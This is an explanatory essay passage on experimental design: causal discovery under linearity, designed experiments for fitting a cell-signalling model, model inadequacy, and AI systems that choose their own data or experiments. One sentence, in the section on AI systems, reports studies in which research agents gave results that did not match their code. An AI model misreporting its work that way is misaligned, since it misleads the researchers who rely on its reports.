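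Hidden causes make the task harder, but assuming that all effects are linear can compensate. Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2013), in *Experiment Selection for Causal Discovery*, explain that researchers can then allow for hidden causes and even feedback. For every pair of variables, they need one experiment that sets the first and leaves the second free, and another that does the reverse. Thirteen experiments are enough for 1,000 variables. There are 1,716 ways to choose six of the thirteen, so each variable can be set in a different six, and for any two variables, each is then set at least once while the other is free.

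Linearity helps because effects along different paths add up. Suppose setting Y one unit higher raises Z by 0.4, and setting X one unit higher raises both Y and Z by 0.5. The path from X through Y accounts for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the change in Z, so we can work out, without setting X and Y together, that X also has a direct effect of 0.3 on Z.

Without linearity or a similar assumption, researchers may need far more demanding experiments. Eberhardt (2013), in *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, gives two models of three variables that predict the same results for passive observation and for every experiment on a single variable. Telling them apart requires an experiment that sets two variables together, which reveals an extra arrow in one model. When there are hidden causes, the worst case requires at least one experiment that sets all but one of the recorded variables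 at once, which for ten genes means controlling nine.

In one of Eberhardt's examples, the rival models predict the same results for every possible experiment on the recorded variables. X affects Z directly, but the effect shows up only if someone also holds the hidden variables fixed. This resembles the earlier example in which a coin determined whether Y copied X or did the opposite, so the effect vanished from every average. Eberhardt does not know how common such cases are in practice, but they show that experiments cannot entirely remove the need for assumptions.

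### Five experiments for 48 rates

The number of interventions needed to find the arrows does not indicate the strength of each effect. The original experiments left the 48 rates in the model of PC12 cells very poorly constrained, and this model became the test case for whether better experiments could determine those strengths. Gutenkunst and colleagues had shown that even near-perfect recordings of such models would leave many parameters uncertain.

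In *Sloppy Models, Parameter Uncertainty, and the Role of Experimental Design*, Apgar, Witmer and colleagues (2010) argued that the problem was the choice of experiments. They simulated 164,500 candidate experiments, which combined different doses of the two growth factors with hundredfold increases or decreases in up to three proteins. The best single experiment could determine 29 of the 48 parameter combinations to within 10%. A program then added experiments one at a time, each time choosing the one that would add most to those already chosen. Five experiments were enough to determine every parameter to within 10%.

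The result depended on how well the experiments complemented one another. When Apgar and colleagues instead chose the experiments that were most informative individually, even 20 of them could not determine all 48 parameters, and random selection did about as well. The kind of intervention also mattered. Changing only the doses of the growth factors could never determine more than 25 parameters, whereas adding changes to one protein at a time determined 45, using 17 experiments.

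The reason lies in how enzymes work. In the model, each enzyme molecule converts its target at a rate of

k × S/(K + S),

where S is the concentration of the target, and k and K are parameters. When S is much smaller than K, the rate is nearly kS/K, so the data determine only the ratio of k to K. An enzyme with k = 10 and K = 100 then behaves almost exactly like one with k = 20 and K = 200. At S = 1, their rates are 0.0990 and 0.0995. At S = 1,000, they are 9.1 and 16.7. An experimenter who makes the cell produce much more of the target protein can therefore separate two parameters that ordinary conditions tie together.

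Chachra, Transtrum and Sethna (2011), in *Comment on “Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design”*, objected that part of the improvement came from a much larger effective number of data points. Hagen, Apgar and colleagues (2011) replied that the parameters are knowable in principle and that designed experiments greatly speed up learning them. Extra data cannot be the whole explanation, because the random sets failed even though their data were counted the same way.

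A more serious weakness was that the program had chosen the experiments using the true parameter values, which no real experimenter knows. Hagen, White and Tidor (2013) removed this advantage in *Convergence in parameters and predictions using computational experimental design*. They treated the published model as the real cell, generated data from it with 10% errors, and hid its parameters from the fitting program. After each experiment, the program refitted the model and used the new estimates, however wrong, to choose the next experiment.

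After one ordinary experiment, six designed ones reduced the calculated uncertainty of every parameter combination to below 10%. On average, two of the 48 estimates were wrong by more than 10%, and none by more than 30%. The fitted model also predicted the activity of Erk, the protein at the end of the pathway, to within 10% in almost all of the 150,475 candidate experiments. The procedure still worked when the changes to protein levels were much stronger or weaker than planned, though it then needed ten experiments. With measurements accurate only to a factor of two, it needed 22.

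Designed experiments have also worked in real cells, on a smaller model. Bandara, Schlöder and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Experimental Design for Parameter Estimation of a Cell Signaling Model*, studied how mouse cells respond to a drug that activates the enzyme PI3K and another that blocks it. The usual protocol, which added the activator and then the blocker ten minutes later, left the model's six main parameters very uncertain. A computer-designed protocol began with a low dose of the activator, then combined a higher dose with the blocker, and then washed the blocker out.

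After two rounds of design and experiment, the average variance of the parameter estimates had fallen from 193.5 to 2.9. Some of this reduction came from having three experiments instead of one, but tripling the data alone would typically reduce the variance only to about a third. The first designed experiment reduced the variance about sixfold, whereas the predicted reduction was more than fiftyfold. These variances are also calculated assuming that the model is right, so they don't measure how far the estimates are from the truth.

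### When better-known parameters predict worse

The PC12 results depended on the model including every reaction that mattered, a condition Apgar and colleagues had stated. Hagen and colleagues violated it by adding one weak reaction to the simulated cell but not to the model they were fitting. The model still fitted the first experiment and two designed ones, but failed after the third.

White and colleagues examined the problem in more detail, using a 70-parameter model as a stand-in for the real cell. This model replaced the simple enzyme formula above with the separate chemical steps behind it. They chose its parameters so that the simple formula would be accurate to within 10% for each reaction. They then used this model to simulate the five experiments that Apgar and colleagues had selected, and fitted the 48-parameter model to the results.

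The simulated experiments supplied 7,000 data points. An adequate model would have had a total squared error of about 7,000, in units of the measurement noise, but this model's was never below 96,000. The typical error from the model's shortcomings was 3.7 times the measurement error.

The parameters were still far better constrained than before, with a nominal uncertainty of less than 40%. But the predictions had become useless, because one standard deviation on either side covered almost the whole range of possible protein activity. The loosely constrained model, fitted to the original experiments, had predicted the results of new interventions correctly.

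This can happen because an experiment that makes a loose parameter affect the measurements may also make an omitted mechanism affect them. The details of how enzymes bind to their targets had little effect on the measurements under the original conditions, but large effects in the designed experiments. White and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 60 parameters to fit all five experiments.

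They found the same effect with real data on how mouse intestinal cells survive radiation. A six-parameter model of DNA repair fitted 19 experiments reasonably well and explained why a large dose followed by a small one had a different effect from the reverse. The team chose nine more conditions from 21,870 candidates to pin down the parameters and repeated seven experiments as a check. The model could not fit the enlarged dataset, and after refitting it no longer predicted that the order of the doses mattered.

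The designed experiments exposed a flaw that was already in the model. This is useful to someone looking for missing mechanisms, especially since the measurements that fit worst suggest where to look. The harm comes from forcing one set of parameters to fit all the data and then trusting its predictions. White and colleagues recommend designing experiments only within conditions where the model is accurate, but admit that those conditions are hard to know in advance. They also suggest choosing experiments that depend on the same parameter combinations as the prediction of interest, and leaving the other parameters loosely constrained.

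Expected information gain has the same limitation, because the calculation simulates results only from models on the list. Suppose every listed model predicts a reading of 10, give or take 0.1. The expected gain from taking that reading is practically zero, yet a result of 12 would count against all of them. Gutenkunst and colleagues therefore recommend using optimal design to make an important prediction more precise, but looking for a firm prediction that is easy to check when the aim is to test the model's assumptions. A research programme that ran only the experiments with the highest expected gain would neglect these checks.

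### AI systems that choose their data

Robot data labelled with actions are much scarcer than video, so developers want to know how little a world model needs. V-JEPA 2, which researchers at Meta released in 2025, first learned from more than a million hours of internet video with no record of actions. The team then trained a version that takes actions into account, using less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. With this model, robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied no training data could pick up objects and put them down elsewhere.

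A likely explanation is that the network had already learned from the video how scenes tend to look and change, so it mainly needed the robot data to learn the effects of the arm's movements. Sixty-two hours of robot data may be enough for moving objects around a table but not for predicting the effects of clumsy or unusual movements. A planner needs those predictions too, because it has to recognise bad actions to avoid them.

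*World Action Verifier* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by having the system choose which actions to learn about. Many earlier methods gathered data where a world model was most uncertain, or where several world models disagreed most. Estimates of uncertainty and disagreement tend to be least reliable where the models have seen little data, which is where they matter most. The new method also uses action-free video.

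1. A network trained partly on video proposes several plausible future scenes.
2. A second network works out which action would lead to each scene. It looks only at the parts of the scene that the action affects, which makes its task easier.
3. The world model predicts the result of each action.
4. The system tries the action whose predicted result differs most from the proposed scene.

In a simple grid world, each model began with 200 labelled examples and then acquired 100 more in each of three rounds. After the second round, this method predicted about as well as an "oracle" that chose examples by looking up the world model's true errors. Random selection did worse because it rarely found the few actions that did more than move the agent. Across nine tasks in simulated environments, the method needed about half as much data as existing methods, and controllers trained with its world models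 performed over 22% better.

In these tests, the method often chose from pools of behaviour that researchers had already recorded, so the task was partly one of searching existing data. A real robot would have to carry out each action, at some risk of damage. The method also looks for large mismatches rather than high information gain, so in principle it could waste effort on random events, like the coin toss. Liu, Feng and colleagues showed that random changes in the scene hardly affected the second network's accuracy, but they did not test whether such changes misled the choice of actions.

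Language models now choose experiments too. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well they do this on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed each experiment and interpreted its result, while a separate AI agent, the same for every model, wrote the code so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. The score is the amount of computing the best human expert on that problem needed to reach a result, divided by the amount the model's experiments needed to reach the same result, so a model that needs half as much scores 2. For the leading models, this score doubled every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since.

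AI research is unusually well suited to collecting data that separate rival models. A researcher can change any setting of a training run, repeat the run exactly and measure everything inside the network, none of which is possible with a patient or a river. But *rTaste* (2026) cites studies in which research agents often failed to complete experiments, reported results that did not match their code, or were poor at judging when they had enough evidence. The last failure matters most here, because an agent that stops too early may settle on whichever model the first few readings happen to favour.

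Researchers are also training models to rank experiments before anyone runs them. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Weston, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) uses such rankings to allocate a fixed amount of computing to the candidates most likely to succeed. This is sensible for improving a product, but finding out which model is right requires experiments that might fail, because a result that is certain in advance can't distinguish between the rival models.

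ARIA's *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026) tests the search for hidden laws more directly by placing an AI system in virtual worlds with simulated instruments. The system has up to 24 hours to act, take measurements and form a theory of the world's rules. The designers know the rules, so they can check the answer, which is rarely possible in real research. The virtual worlds omit the faulty instruments and contaminated samples of a real laboratory.

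### Experiments that are too costly, harmful or impossible

A less informative experiment can be better value if its readings are cheap enough. In the example of the two substances, 190 readings of the total were as informative as four readings taken after removing one substance. At $1 each, the 190 ordinary readings cost $190. The four readings with the removal cost only $40 at $10 each, but $400 at $100 each, which makes passive measurement the better choice. More passive readings can replace an intervention when the rival models predict nearly the same passive data, but not when their predictions are identical.

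Ethics rules out some informative experiments, such as assigning people at random to smoke for 20 years. Many useful treatments raise no such objection, and a randomised trial is easiest to justify when experts do not know which treatment is better. A trial can also be most informative then, because the entropy of two rival models is highest when they are equally likely. The case for continuing a trial weakens as evidence accumulates. In 2002, investigators stopped the Women's Health Initiative's trial of combined hormones about three years early because the harms outweighed the benefits.

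A similar restriction applies to world models trained for medicine or driving. To learn by experiment how a patient responds to a bad dose, or how a car handles at a dangerous speed, the system would have to cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. It can use records of past accidents, but these are as ambiguous as any other passive record. Simulators are safer and can show where two models disagree, but not which one is right.

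Where intervention is impossible, researchers can still choose what to observe and when. Astronomers in 1919 could not move the Sun, so they travelled to where an eclipse would make the stars beside it visible. The measurement from Príncipe had a standard error of about 0.44 arcseconds, so Einstein's prediction differed by about 2σ from that of the theory in which light falls as matter does. One such measurement separates the two theories about as well as 400 readings for which the gap is 0.1σ.

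For some systems, no such opportunity is in sight, or the available instruments can provide only part of the data needed. A spacecraft in orbit around Uranus could map the planet's gravity much more accurately than astronomers can now. This would narrow the range of possible densities, but Morf and Helled found models with nearly the same density at every depth and very different amounts of rock. A probe dropped into the atmosphere could measure the composition directly, but only in the outermost layers before the pressure crushed it.
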